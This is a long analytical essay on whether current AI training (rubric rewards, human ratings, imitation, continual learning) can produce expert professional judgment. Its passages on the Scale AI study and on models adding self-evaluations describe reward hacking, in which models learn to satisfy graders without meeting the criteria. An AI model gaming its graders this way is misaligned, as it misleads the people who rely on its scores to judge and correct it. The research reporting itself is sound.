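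An argument might have 100 steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be right. If exactly one is wrong, a critic who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The critic could instead point out that, if errors are independent, all 100 steps will be right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). But the same is true of a sound argument of the same length whose steps look equally likely to be right, so a judge who rejected one argument for this reason would have to reject both. Training makes the problem more pressing, because rewarding a model whenever all its steps pass inspection doesn't favor sound arguments over unsound ones that pass equally well.

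In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras made some progress on this by designing a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. Their proof assumes, roughly, that small errors in judging the steps do not change the conclusion. That assumption fails for the valuation above, and would fail for many professional judgments that add up a large number of uncertain estimates.

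### Training a model on a rubric

Premise 4 is about training, and here the checks usually take the form of a rubric. The model writes several answers to a task, a grader marks each weighted criterion as met or not met, and training favors the answers that score above their average. In its simplest form, the score, R, is

R = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

A criterion can also describe a fault, and an answer earns its weight by avoiding that fault. If the list has only one criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests, R is either 1 or 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) therefore treats verifiable rewards as a special case of rubric rewards. On this view, extending the method from mathematics to legal advice only requires a longer list of criteria.

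The trouble starts when one criterion matters much more than the others. Suppose a client wants to get out of a supply contract, and the right to terminate it lapses in nine days. A law firm trains a model on this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that the right to terminate lapses in nine days | 5 | no | yes |
| Tells the client what to do next | 3 | yes | yes |
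| Summarizes the relevant case law | 3 | yes | no |
| Predicts how the supplier will respond | 2 | yes | no |
| Follows the firm's format | 2 | yes | no |
| Score | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

Memo B is thin, but the client can act on it. Memo A looks more professional, but a client who followed it would lose the right to leave the contract. If these are the only two answers, their average score is 0.60, so training pushes the model toward Memo A and away from Memo B.

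Dawes found that weights hardly matter, but here they decide which memo scores higher. His variables could make up for each other. An applicant with slightly lower grades and slightly higher test scores may be just as promising, but no amount of case law makes up for a missed deadline. Adding up points suits judgments in which strengths offset weaknesses, and many professional failures can't be offset.

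The firm could raise the weight on the deadline. Memo B outscores Memo A once that weight is above 7, but the weight has to be above 10, the total of all the other weights, to ensure that no memo can miss the deadline and still win. A pass-or-fail gate does this more simply, by giving every memo that misses the deadline a score of 0. Memo A then gets 0, Memo B keeps its 0.53, and training favors Memo B.

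The gate works only because the rubric's author knew about the deadline and wrote a criterion for it. She also needs to word that criterion carefully, because a memo that lists the deadline eleventh among fourteen "points to consider" could otherwise pass, even though a busy client might never read that far. And a memo can satisfy all five criteria while misstating the law, because none of them covers whether the memo is correct.

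Gates can also leave the model with nothing to learn from when every attempt misses the deadline and scores 0. Without the gate, the scores would differ and the model would keep learning, but it would learn to write better versions of Memo A.

### Experiments with rubric rewards

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the data company Scale AI tested how far training on rubrics can go wrong. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained it separately with a weak grader and a strong one, and a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the grading. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92%.

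At regular intervals, the team checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, the rejected share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training, so the model was increasingly learning to satisfy the grader without satisfying the criteria. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak grader made them about seven times as often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, and accepted something merely similar to what the criterion required.

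The results so far favor the decomposition argument, because companies can pay for better graders. But even after the model was trained with the strong grader, judges with and without the rubric disagreed about whether it had improved. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

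A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way an answer could mislead someone. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43% for things to include, but fell from 52% to 50% for things to avoid or get right.

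This is strong evidence that a rubric score can rise while the work gets worse, but much weaker evidence of a limit on what rubric training can achieve. The model was small by 2026 standards, the team trained it only once in each condition, and the judges were language models. The strong grader also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The team did not try the obvious next step of training on rubrics that give errors more weight.

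Other researchers have tried related fixes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2026), who wrote rubrics for math problems that deduct points for faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct. He and colleagues (2025) noticed models adding long evaluations of their own work that could fool the grader, and proposed criteria to counter this. Each fix addresses a fault people had already noticed, so how far this approach can go depends on whether people find new faults faster than training produces them.

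### Whole rubrics and split ones

The decomposition argument also assumes that graders do better with small questions than with large ones. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of grading with a language model. The test material was school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests, all of which experts had already scored. In the simplest method, the model read the whole rubric and gave one score. In another, it scored smaller criteria, and a program combined the results using weights. The other three methods were having a model rewrite the rubric before using it, having models check long lists of items one at a time, and using software to tune the instructions automatically.

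The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale.

| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Smaller weighted criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Rubric after a model's rewrite | 13.1% | 43.6% |

Dev and colleagues tested five models on these two sets, and in all ten cases the models did better with the whole rubric than with the rubric split up. Results were more mixed for lists of specific items. On the biology questions, where experts had listed up to 22 things an answer should contain, checking the items separately cut the error of a weak model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%, but did not help GPT-4.1.

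This result and Dawes's finding that people do better when they judge the parts and leave the combining to a formula can both be true. The formulas Dawes discusses predicted outcomes separate from the expert's opinion, such as a student's later grades. Dev and colleagues compared the models with experts' overall scores, and if those scores reflect an overall impression, a grader that also forms one has an advantage. Which finding applies to professional work depends on whether the aim is to make correct judgments or to agree with a senior colleague.

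The RAND results may also overstate the harm that splitting would do in training. A grader that marks every answer 20 points too low has a large error, but training compares answers to the same task with each other, so the 20 points cancel out. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights, which they had tuned on artificial examples, were part of the problem. They also left out models that reason before answering, which might handle the smaller questions better. Even so, splitting a rubric clearly doesn't guarantee better grading, so the first thing to try is the whole rubric with a better grader.

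### The cost of writing it down

In September 2026 the programmer Jay Kruer argued that the main obstacle is the labor the checks require. His essay, *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, responds to AI's success on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He calls this the best possible case for AI, because mathematicians had spent decades making the question exact. He thinks that for most work, only an exact specification by an expert can stop models from gaming their rewards. Few experts in any field are also good at writing specifications, and writing one can take more labor than doing the job from an informal description.

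Kruer's main example is chip design, where he says a typical processor project has about three engineers who specify and test for every one who designs. The ratio is anecdotal, and chips are an extreme case because mistakes in a finished chip are so expensive to fix. His other point applies more widely. People often find out what they want only by doing the work, so they can't write the specification first. A lawyer may discover halfway through a memo that the client's real problem is a different contract. Kruer considers human review the best alternative, but reviewers can't keep up with the volume that models produce, and a skilled deceiver can get past them.

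Specifying a task can be worth the cost for a company that trains models even when it isn't for one that uses them. If specifying a memo costs three times as much as writing it, nobody would do it for a single memo. But it could easily be worth it for training if the model then wrote thousands of other memos better. Kruer would reply that models improve only on tasks very close to the ones they trained on. If he is right, a company would have to keep paying for new specifications, and his cost argument would apply to training too.

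A more direct reply is that models can write the rubrics. The Scale AI team took its rubrics from a collection that software had generated from example answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) goes further and has the grader adapt its criteria to each pair of answers it compares, under a general set of principles. An expert then only has to write the principles. The same paper describes work by Xu and colleagues that alternates between training the model that writes rubrics and the model that applies them, so that both can improve.

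The evidence on quality is less encouraging. When Dev and colleagues had models rewrite rubrics, the results ranged from slightly better to much worse. The generated rubrics in the Scale AI experiment gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, compared with 76% in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different questions, but it suggests automatic drafting makes rubrics cheaper to produce without making them better at catching errors.

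In the contract example, a model that drafts the rubric has to identify the deadline as decisive. If it could do that reliably from the client's documents alone, it would already have much of the judgment that the training is meant to produce. The task is easier if the model has information that the model writing the memo lacks, such as a partner's corrections or a record of how the matter ended. A law firm with ten years of corrected memos could probably generate useful rubrics at low cost, but a research group choosing its next project has much less information of this kind.

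## The argument that judgment needs tacit knowledge and learning from experience

Ten years of corrected memos would show a model what a firm's partners changed, but often not why they stopped at one clause and skimmed the next. Many people who expect current training to fall short think this knowledge comes only from experience. They make four arguments for this, about tacit knowledge, learning on the job, choosing one's own goals, and the work that falls between defined tasks. Someone can accept one and reject the rest, and each suggests a different remedy.

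### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi pointed out that universities put great effort into practical classes that teach students to recognize diseases, rocks and plants, because written descriptions aren't enough.

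The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, used this idea to argue that there are limits to what computers can do. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages of skill. A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed because an instructor told her to. By the middle stage she notices more details than she can handle, so she picks a plan and attends to whatever matters for it. An expert sees what matters, and usually what to do about it, without applying rules. In one of the brothers' tests, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. He can't have been consciously working through many lines of play, though his brain may have been following rules he wasn't aware of.

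The argument against computers runs:

1. Expert judgment depends on kinds of recognition that experts can't turn into rules.
2. Computers can only follow rules that people have written for them.
3. So computers can't have expert judgment.

Premise 2 fairly described the expert systems of the 1980s, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and coding what they said, but it is false of neural networks. A face-recognition program learns from labelled photographs without being told which features to use, so Polanyi's own example now counts against the premise. Language models also write grammatical English, although no linguist has written down all of its rules.

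The argument still has some force against rubrics, because whoever writes one has to put into words what a good lawyer sees. Training on comparisons avoids this problem, because the model can learn from a partner's preference for one memo over another even when the partner can't explain it.

In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers accepted that a neural network could learn without rules, but they doubted that it would generalize correctly from its examples. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and they thought a machine would need something like human needs and a human body to pick out the same ones people do. Language models have got much further without bodies than this argument suggests, but people still complain about how they generalize.

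A better defense of the argument is that much expert practice leaves no record to train on. Roberts and Wilkins mention watching the other side's face when they dislike a contract term, and having a senior partner criticize your draft in detail and explain why. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) answers that a company could simply pay enough people to let it record them at work, then train on the recordings. The recordings would capture the face and the partner's explanation, but not a risk that the partner briefly considered and dismissed, because on video this is hard to distinguish from not noticing the risk.

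But a model doesn't always need the expert's cues. The nurses who recognized infections in newborns couldn't at first explain how they did it. A model could learn the same skill by comparing the babies' heart rates and temperatures with the results of later blood tests. Tacit knowledge is most likely to be an obstacle where nobody records the cues and the outcomes arrive late or never. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, many of the decisions where long experience helps people least are also of this kind.

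### Learning on the job

Even a model trained on everything experts know would start each new job with no experience of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is the main reason large companies haven't changed more of how they work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he says he spent probably over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rates them five out of ten at these tasks. A new human editor might start no better, but his editors became very good over time by noticing small things themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

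Patel compares instructing models to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel does not think reinforcement learning solves the problem either, since his editors improved without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work.

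He argues that employees are valuable largely because they have accumulated months of correction and context, and that a model can't do this. He concludes that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even with more data about the tasks.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, says people know very little compared with a language model and rely on continual learning instead (interview excerpt reposted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He imagines building a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little and then goes out to learn a job. He says present models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference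 but would not transform what models can do.

A better memory would address the problem Patel describes, that a model forgets everything overnight, but even a perfect memory wouldn't help much with Sutskever's, that a model learns too little from each example. A partner who corrects an associate five times a day for six months makes about 625 corrections, which can turn a good associate into a trusted one. At that rate, a model that needs 50,000 examples to learn the same habits would take about 40 years.

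Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the most general case. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen when the models act. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any model or simulator that a model has to keep correcting its approximations as it goes. They call this the big world hypothesis. If it is true, no training that ends before release can be enough, so Sutton considers synthetic data "a big mistake". He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, though it isn't clear how to measure this.

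The big world hypothesis is plausible, but it applies to people too. No lawyer has an accurate picture of the whole legal system, yet clients still trust some lawyers. Whether a model can meet the senior standard depends on how quickly the job changes and how much harm outdated knowledge would do. A model with fixed weights may be fine for contract law, which changes slowly, but poor at advising a company during a takeover.

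### Substitutes for learning on the job

The obvious reply to Patel is that a system can store what it learns outside the model's weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. For example, a law firm could store every correction its partners make and have the model look up the relevant ones before it starts a memo.

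Patel's own experience gives this reply some support. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he rewrites one and shows it the result. So the model can learn from a correction, but it loses the lesson when the session ends. Keeping the corrections is practical. If each of the associate's 625 corrections takes 150 words, they total about 94,000 words, the length of a novel, and current models can read that much at once.

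Patel answers that summaries leave out too much. The programming tool Claude Code condenses a long session into a summary when it runs out of room. He found that it would then often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. Keeping the full record would fix that example, but the model would still have to find the right passage at the right moment. An associate who has learned that a client hates surprises reads every document with that in mind, without having to look it up.

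Corrections also don't cover everything there is to learn. Patel's editors got better partly by noticing things that nobody had pointed out to them. A model that stores only what people tell it will miss those lessons. It could instead also review its own finished work and write down what it would do differently, but how well that works depends on whether it can recognize its mistakes, which already takes some judgment.

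Another substitute is experience from many workplaces. A lawyer joining her fifth firm needs fewer corrections than she did at her first, because she knows what partners usually care about. A company that trains a model on work from thousands of firms could give it far more of this general experience than any person has. Patel accepts a version of this point. He expects that once models can learn on the job, their copies will be able to pool what they learn, so that one model in effect learns every job at once. But even with pooled experience, a model would have to learn from notes, or be told, that a particular client once lost a case over a missed deadline and now wants every date in bold on the first page.

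Patel also poses a dilemma, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies now pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. Patel may well be right about the second case, but human-level AI is a higher bar than professional judgment. A model trained on an enormous amount of tax law could reach the senior standard in that field and still be unable to learn video editing from a week of corrections.

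### Continual learning in 2026

One obstacle to continuing to train a model while it works is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights support many skills, so adjusting them to suit one law firm can make the model worse at chemistry or French. Companies can reduce the damage by mixing old material into the new training, but that makes every update more expensive.

A network can also lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small number of the network's least useful units so that some are always fresh. Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind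 this method. However, the experiments mostly concerned the loss of the ability to learn rather than forgetting, and used networks far smaller than a leading language model.

Even a technical solution would leave practical difficulties. A company tests a model for safety before releasing it, and the results are less informative if the model later changes. If a law firm's confidential files affect the weights, the firm will want a guarantee that no other client can extract them. Separate weights for each client would solve that problem but would give up the pooled experience that makes the idea attractive.

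In December 2025 Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Earlier that year he had given even odds that by 2032 a model would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. The notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps and searches are a step toward continual learning, but they do not change its weights. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, but have not yet done so.

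Models can also learn from work more slowly under current training, through the practice tasks that companies make from customers' sessions. If new models come out every few months, this may be fast enough to correct mistakes that many customers see, but it won't help a single client who needs a mistake fixed within days.

### Choosing one's own goals

Another argument starts from what reinforcement learning gives a model credit for. Leaving out some refinements, the adjustment to the weights after each attempt is

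adjustment ∝ (reward − average reward) × Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenₜ | request, earlier tokens)

The symbol ∇ is the direction to change the weights to make a token more likely. The sum includes every token the model wrote. The request affects each token's probability, but it has no term in the sum because the model didn't write it. Suppose an engineer asks a model to find out why a network is slow, and the model succeeds. Training makes the model's good search methods more likely, but it doesn't make the model better at deciding to investigate the network, because the engineer made that decision.

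People who make this argument conclude more generally that training shapes only what the learner was responsible for. On this view, a model that is always given its goals will learn to carry them out but not to choose between them. They think this explains models' weak research taste better than the usual explanation, that taste has no verifiable reward. They point out that people develop taste from noisy, incomplete feedback, which only has to keep a learner's own sense of quality roughly accurate.

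Their most vivid evidence is an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a striped chamber. In each pair, one kitten walked around in a harness that moved a small gondola carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to put out their paws when lowered towards a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The education researcher Manu Kapur found something similar in classrooms, where students who struggled with a problem before the teacher explained it did better on new problems than students who heard the explanation first.

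On this view, a model learns passively during pretraining. It predicts text that others wrote and has no influence on what it reads next. A mathematician reading a difficult paper slows down where she feels unsure, but a model in pretraining can't, which may be one reason it needs so much more text than she does. The argument also makes a stronger claim, that pretraining fixes most of a network's structure and later training can only refine what is already there. Its supporters conclude that a model would have to act and choose from the start of training to develop real taste.

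These steps are not equally well supported. The claim about credit follows directly from the equation. The step from kittens to language models is an analogy, and so is its supporters' comparison of training to the way a child's brain loses unused connections. The kittens from the gondola also behaved normally after about two days of moving around freely in the light, which doesn't fit the argument. If the analogy holds, a passive start does no lasting harm as long as active practice follows, as it does in current training.

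The claim that later training can only sharpen a model is partly based on the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin (2018) found that a large untrained network contains much smaller ones that, trained alone, can do about as well as the whole network. This doesn't show that later training can't add anything. Cheng and colleagues' finding that a model seldom used new strategies after reinforcement learning fits the claim better, but it comes from mathematics problems set by people. Even supporters of the argument report that models acquire new abilities after pretraining, such as recognizing their own text.

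The simplest objection is that a company can let the model choose the goal. It could give the model a large program and a week of computing time, ask for whatever improvement would help users most, and reward the result. Because the model's output would include its choice of goal, the reward would train that choice too. This already happens to a smaller extent, since a model working on a long task has to decide what to look into first. The remaining difficulty is measuring whether users were better off, which may take months. So the argument is a good criticism of practice tasks with preset goals, but it gives little reason to think that current training could not include other kinds.

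### Work between tasks

In a July 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that AI will do any work that someone can specify precisely enough to count as a task. He expects people to keep what economists call interstitial tasks, where part of the work is figuring out what to do next. He points to "unknown unknowns" and argues that if a job is unlike anything anyone has done before, nobody can be sure an AI will do it even reasonably well.

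Others have reached similar conclusions. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a new book by three economists who expect the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, to survive AI. In June 2026 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at what software engineers think resists automation and, as Willison reports, identified three things: deciding what to build, checking and taking responsibility for the result, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. Narayanan had earlier pointed out that the number of radiologists kept growing even though he knew of no task in radiology at which people still beat AI.

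One objection is that a lot of work looks impossible to specify only because nobody has tried. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), Stanford researchers found 79 tasks missing from O\*NET, the official American database of what jobs involve, simply by interviewing workers in six occupations.

The prediction is also hard to prove wrong. Once someone describes a piece of in-between work clearly enough to give it to a model, it counts as a task, so the model's success no longer contradicts Narayanan. A fair test would specify the situation without saying what there is to notice. For example, the engineer has precise instructions for fixing an export button, but they don't mention the more important problem she finds, which is that customers' records have been missing for a year.

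It matters whether a model lacks tacit knowledge because of its own limits or because of how an organization uses it. Suppose an office manager realizes that two departments plan to move onto the same floor in the same week. Nobody asked her to check, but she has lunch with people from both. A model that deals with each department separately would miss the clash, and so would a manager who worked in another building. Giving the model both sets of plans might solve the problem. If it still missed the clash, or noticed it and didn't mention it, its judgment would be at fault.

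Much of what Narayanan describes is about organizations. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, that AI will do for mental work what cranes did for physical work. People could have built cranes that run themselves, he said, but decided it was too dangerous, so an operator still chooses where the beam goes. That decision is about who should be in charge, and people could stick to it even if the machine were better at placing beams. In his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan also argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

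*Don't write off human labor yet* takes this further and treats specifying what to make as an expression of human will, which machines can inform but not replace. This may be a good reason to expect people to keep some jobs, but it has no bearing on how good models can become. For example, a client has the right to decide whether to settle her case, however good her lawyer's judgment is.

Part of Narayanan's argument concerns models. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organizations doing real work. This is close to Patel's view, and it implies a delay more than a permanent limit. Unger and Narayanan (2026) are more pessimistic in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, where they call some of the most ambitious attempts to automate all human labor "deeply unpromising" on technical as well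 as economic grounds. But automating all labor is a much larger goal than reaching the senior standard in one profession.

### A senior partner's records

A hypothetical model has been trained on the complete records of a senior law partner, including every draft, email and recorded call from 25 years and the outcome of each matter. It has learned to do what she would have done. Her failures are all in its training data, but it has never had a decision of its own go wrong.

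Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that when a program is trained only to copy an expert, its expected number of errors can grow with the square of the job's length. The expert's records contain few of the situations that the program's own mistakes lead to, so it may not learn how to recover from them. Suppose a job takes twenty decisions and the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. If it always recovers immediately, it makes an average of 0.4 wrong decisions per job. If it gets every decision wrong after its first mistake, the average is about 3.7.

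Practice can fix much of this, even without real clients. Reinforcement learning lets a model make its own mistakes and learn which recoveries work. Roberts and Wilkins doubt that simulated experience is enough for junior lawyers, because people pay more attention when a client's money or freedom is at stake. They note that pilots must still serve as co-pilots before they fly alone, even though aviation has relied heavily on simulators for years. Training changes a model's weights whether or not anything is at stake, so the point about attention may not apply to models. But the limits of simulators do apply if simulated clients never lie or change their minds the way real ones do.

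If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, the model will match the partner on work she did in writing but do worse where she relied on things missing from the records, such as how a witness behaved over lunch. Better records would then help the model more than extra practice.

If the obstacle is that the model doesn't learn on the job, it will do well in its first month, especially with clients who appear in the files. By the end of the year, a good associate who started at the same time will have overtaken it on new clients, unless the firm's notes keep the model up to date. In Sutskever's version of the argument, the model will also need far more corrections than the associate, even with perfect notes.

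The agency argument instead predicts that the model will carry out the partner's strategies expertly but choose badly when it has to decide which claim to build a new case around. It also predicts that the model will improve with a few thousand practice cases in which it picks the claim and sees the result, but not with another partner's records.

On Narayanan's account, the firm may never find out how good the model is, because it will insist that a partner make the decisions and sign the advice. If the firm did give the model the partner's access and authority, the model's work would be as good as hers, provided the limit lay only in the organization. If the limit lay in the model, its work would be sound until a matter arrived that was unlike anything in the files.

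## Whether a model can outperform the people it learns from

A model trained on the partner's records has only her work to learn from, so it seems the model could at best match her. In a June 2026 post, the venture capitalist Martin Casado suggested more broadly that models bound by human data may stay "a B+ player". Most pretraining text comes from people of mixed ability, and many of the later rewards are based on human opinions. If he is right, current training has a ceiling in sense (c), set by the ability of the people models learn from.

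### Averaging out mistakes

A model can outperform every person it learns from if they make different mistakes. The argument that a copy can't be better than the original therefore fails when there are many originals. Suppose a client asks five lawyers whether she will win her case. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be more accurate than any of the five lawyers.

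In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a chess model can outperform the players it learns from. They trained small language models on game records from the website Lichess, leaving out players rated above a certain limit. The models only learned to continue the record of a game, and were not given the board, the rules or any reward for winning. With the limit at 1000 or 1300, the model played at a rating of about 1500. With the limit at 1500, it did no better than the best players in its data.

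The gains depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors the most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a player would, blunders included. Close to 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best of the players it learned from, because its play is an average of theirs. At 0.001, the model in effect takes a majority vote. If most weak players would find the right move and the others would blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions.

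The failure at 1500 matters more for professional judgment than the two successes. To explain it, the researchers argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Moves also varied less in the stronger group's games. Experienced professionals probably already avoid many careless mistakes, which leaves fewer for a vote to remove. The researchers also say their result isn't evidence that a model could find solutions that no human expert could.

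A model can outperform the people it learns from in at least three ways. One is voting, where the model gives the most common answer among them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in different ways, voting alone brought the model above 80% accuracy. A model can also rely on different experts for different questions, which works if people write mostly about what they know. Finally, it can combine two facts that no single expert knew together.

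The second of these may explain a result in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with groups of intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. The model got 13 cases right that most physicians in both groups got wrong. It also solved every case that most of the senior physicians solved. Everyone missed four cases. Few doctors ever see these diseases, but the model has probably read reports by those who have.

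Relying on the right expert is harder when nobody can tell who that is. Lawyers write most of the text on force majeure, and they mostly know the subject. But in Tetlock's study, the forecasters who were surest of one big idea did worse than chance, and there is no reason to think that such people write less than others.

### Mistakes a profession shares

If the five lawyers are all wrong in the same 30% of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, their majority is still right only 70% of the time. Most real groups fall in between. For example, the five might all be wrong in the same 20% of cases and make independent mistakes in the rest. If each is right 70% of the time overall, the majority is right about 79% of the time, and adding more lawyers can't raise that above 80%.

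Doctors' diagnostic mistakes are largely independent. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases that physicians and medical students had diagnosed separately online. One person's top three diagnoses included the right one 62.5% of the time, while the top three from nine people's merged lists included it 85.6% of the time. On specialist cases, the merged lists of two non-specialists reached 77.7%, compared with 66.3% for a single specialist in the field.

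Doctors also share mistakes, and no amount of merging would reveal those. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 1,644 trials that tested an established medical practice. In 396 of them (24%), the practice turned out to be no better than an older or lesser one. National guidelines, for instance, recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings got clots and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more harm. Nine doctors who followed the guidelines would all have given the same wrong advice. (The 24% is not an estimate for medicine as a whole, since researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt.)

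Mistakes are mostly independent when they come from tiredness, haste or an overlooked detail, but mostly shared when they come from common training, common incentives or the same misleading evidence. Goldberg's psychologists seem to have made both kinds. Averaging their ratings improved accuracy, but the average was still much less accurate than the best weighted sum of the same test scores.

A majority vote can also discard the best answer, as when only one lawyer in five notices that the right to terminate a contract lapses in nine days. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Meeting the senior standard often depends on noticing what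 most people miss, so a model that learned only to give the usual answer would be reliable on routine work but weak on the cases where a client most needs a senior lawyer.

A model can, however, give correct answers that a group of its teachers would miss. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) merged the diagnoses of five physicians and found that the combined list still missed the right answer in 22% of cases. Five language models, all now several generations old, each listed the right answer in 17% to 32% of the cases the physicians missed. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so combining several models may add less than their number suggests.

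### Ratings as a reward

Reinforcement learning on human ratings avoids part of the problem, because people can recognize work that is better than their own. The four lawyers who overlooked the deadline would probably prefer a memo that mentioned it. A model could therefore learn to write better memos than any of its raters could. But it trains mostly against a grader that predicts the ratings, and those predictions have their own errors.

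In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is trained too hard against such a grader. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" grader instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller graders to predict its choices. They then either selected answers that a small grader scored highly or trained a model to produce them, and checked the results with the gold grader.

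In the simpler method, best-of-n, a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the small grader. The quality of that answer, as measured by the gold grader, followed this formula:

quality = d(a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would usually write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it grows slowly with n. The number a reflects how much the small grader helps at first, and b reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that help. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. When d is 10, quality is back to its starting level of 0, although the score the small grader gives has risen the whole way.

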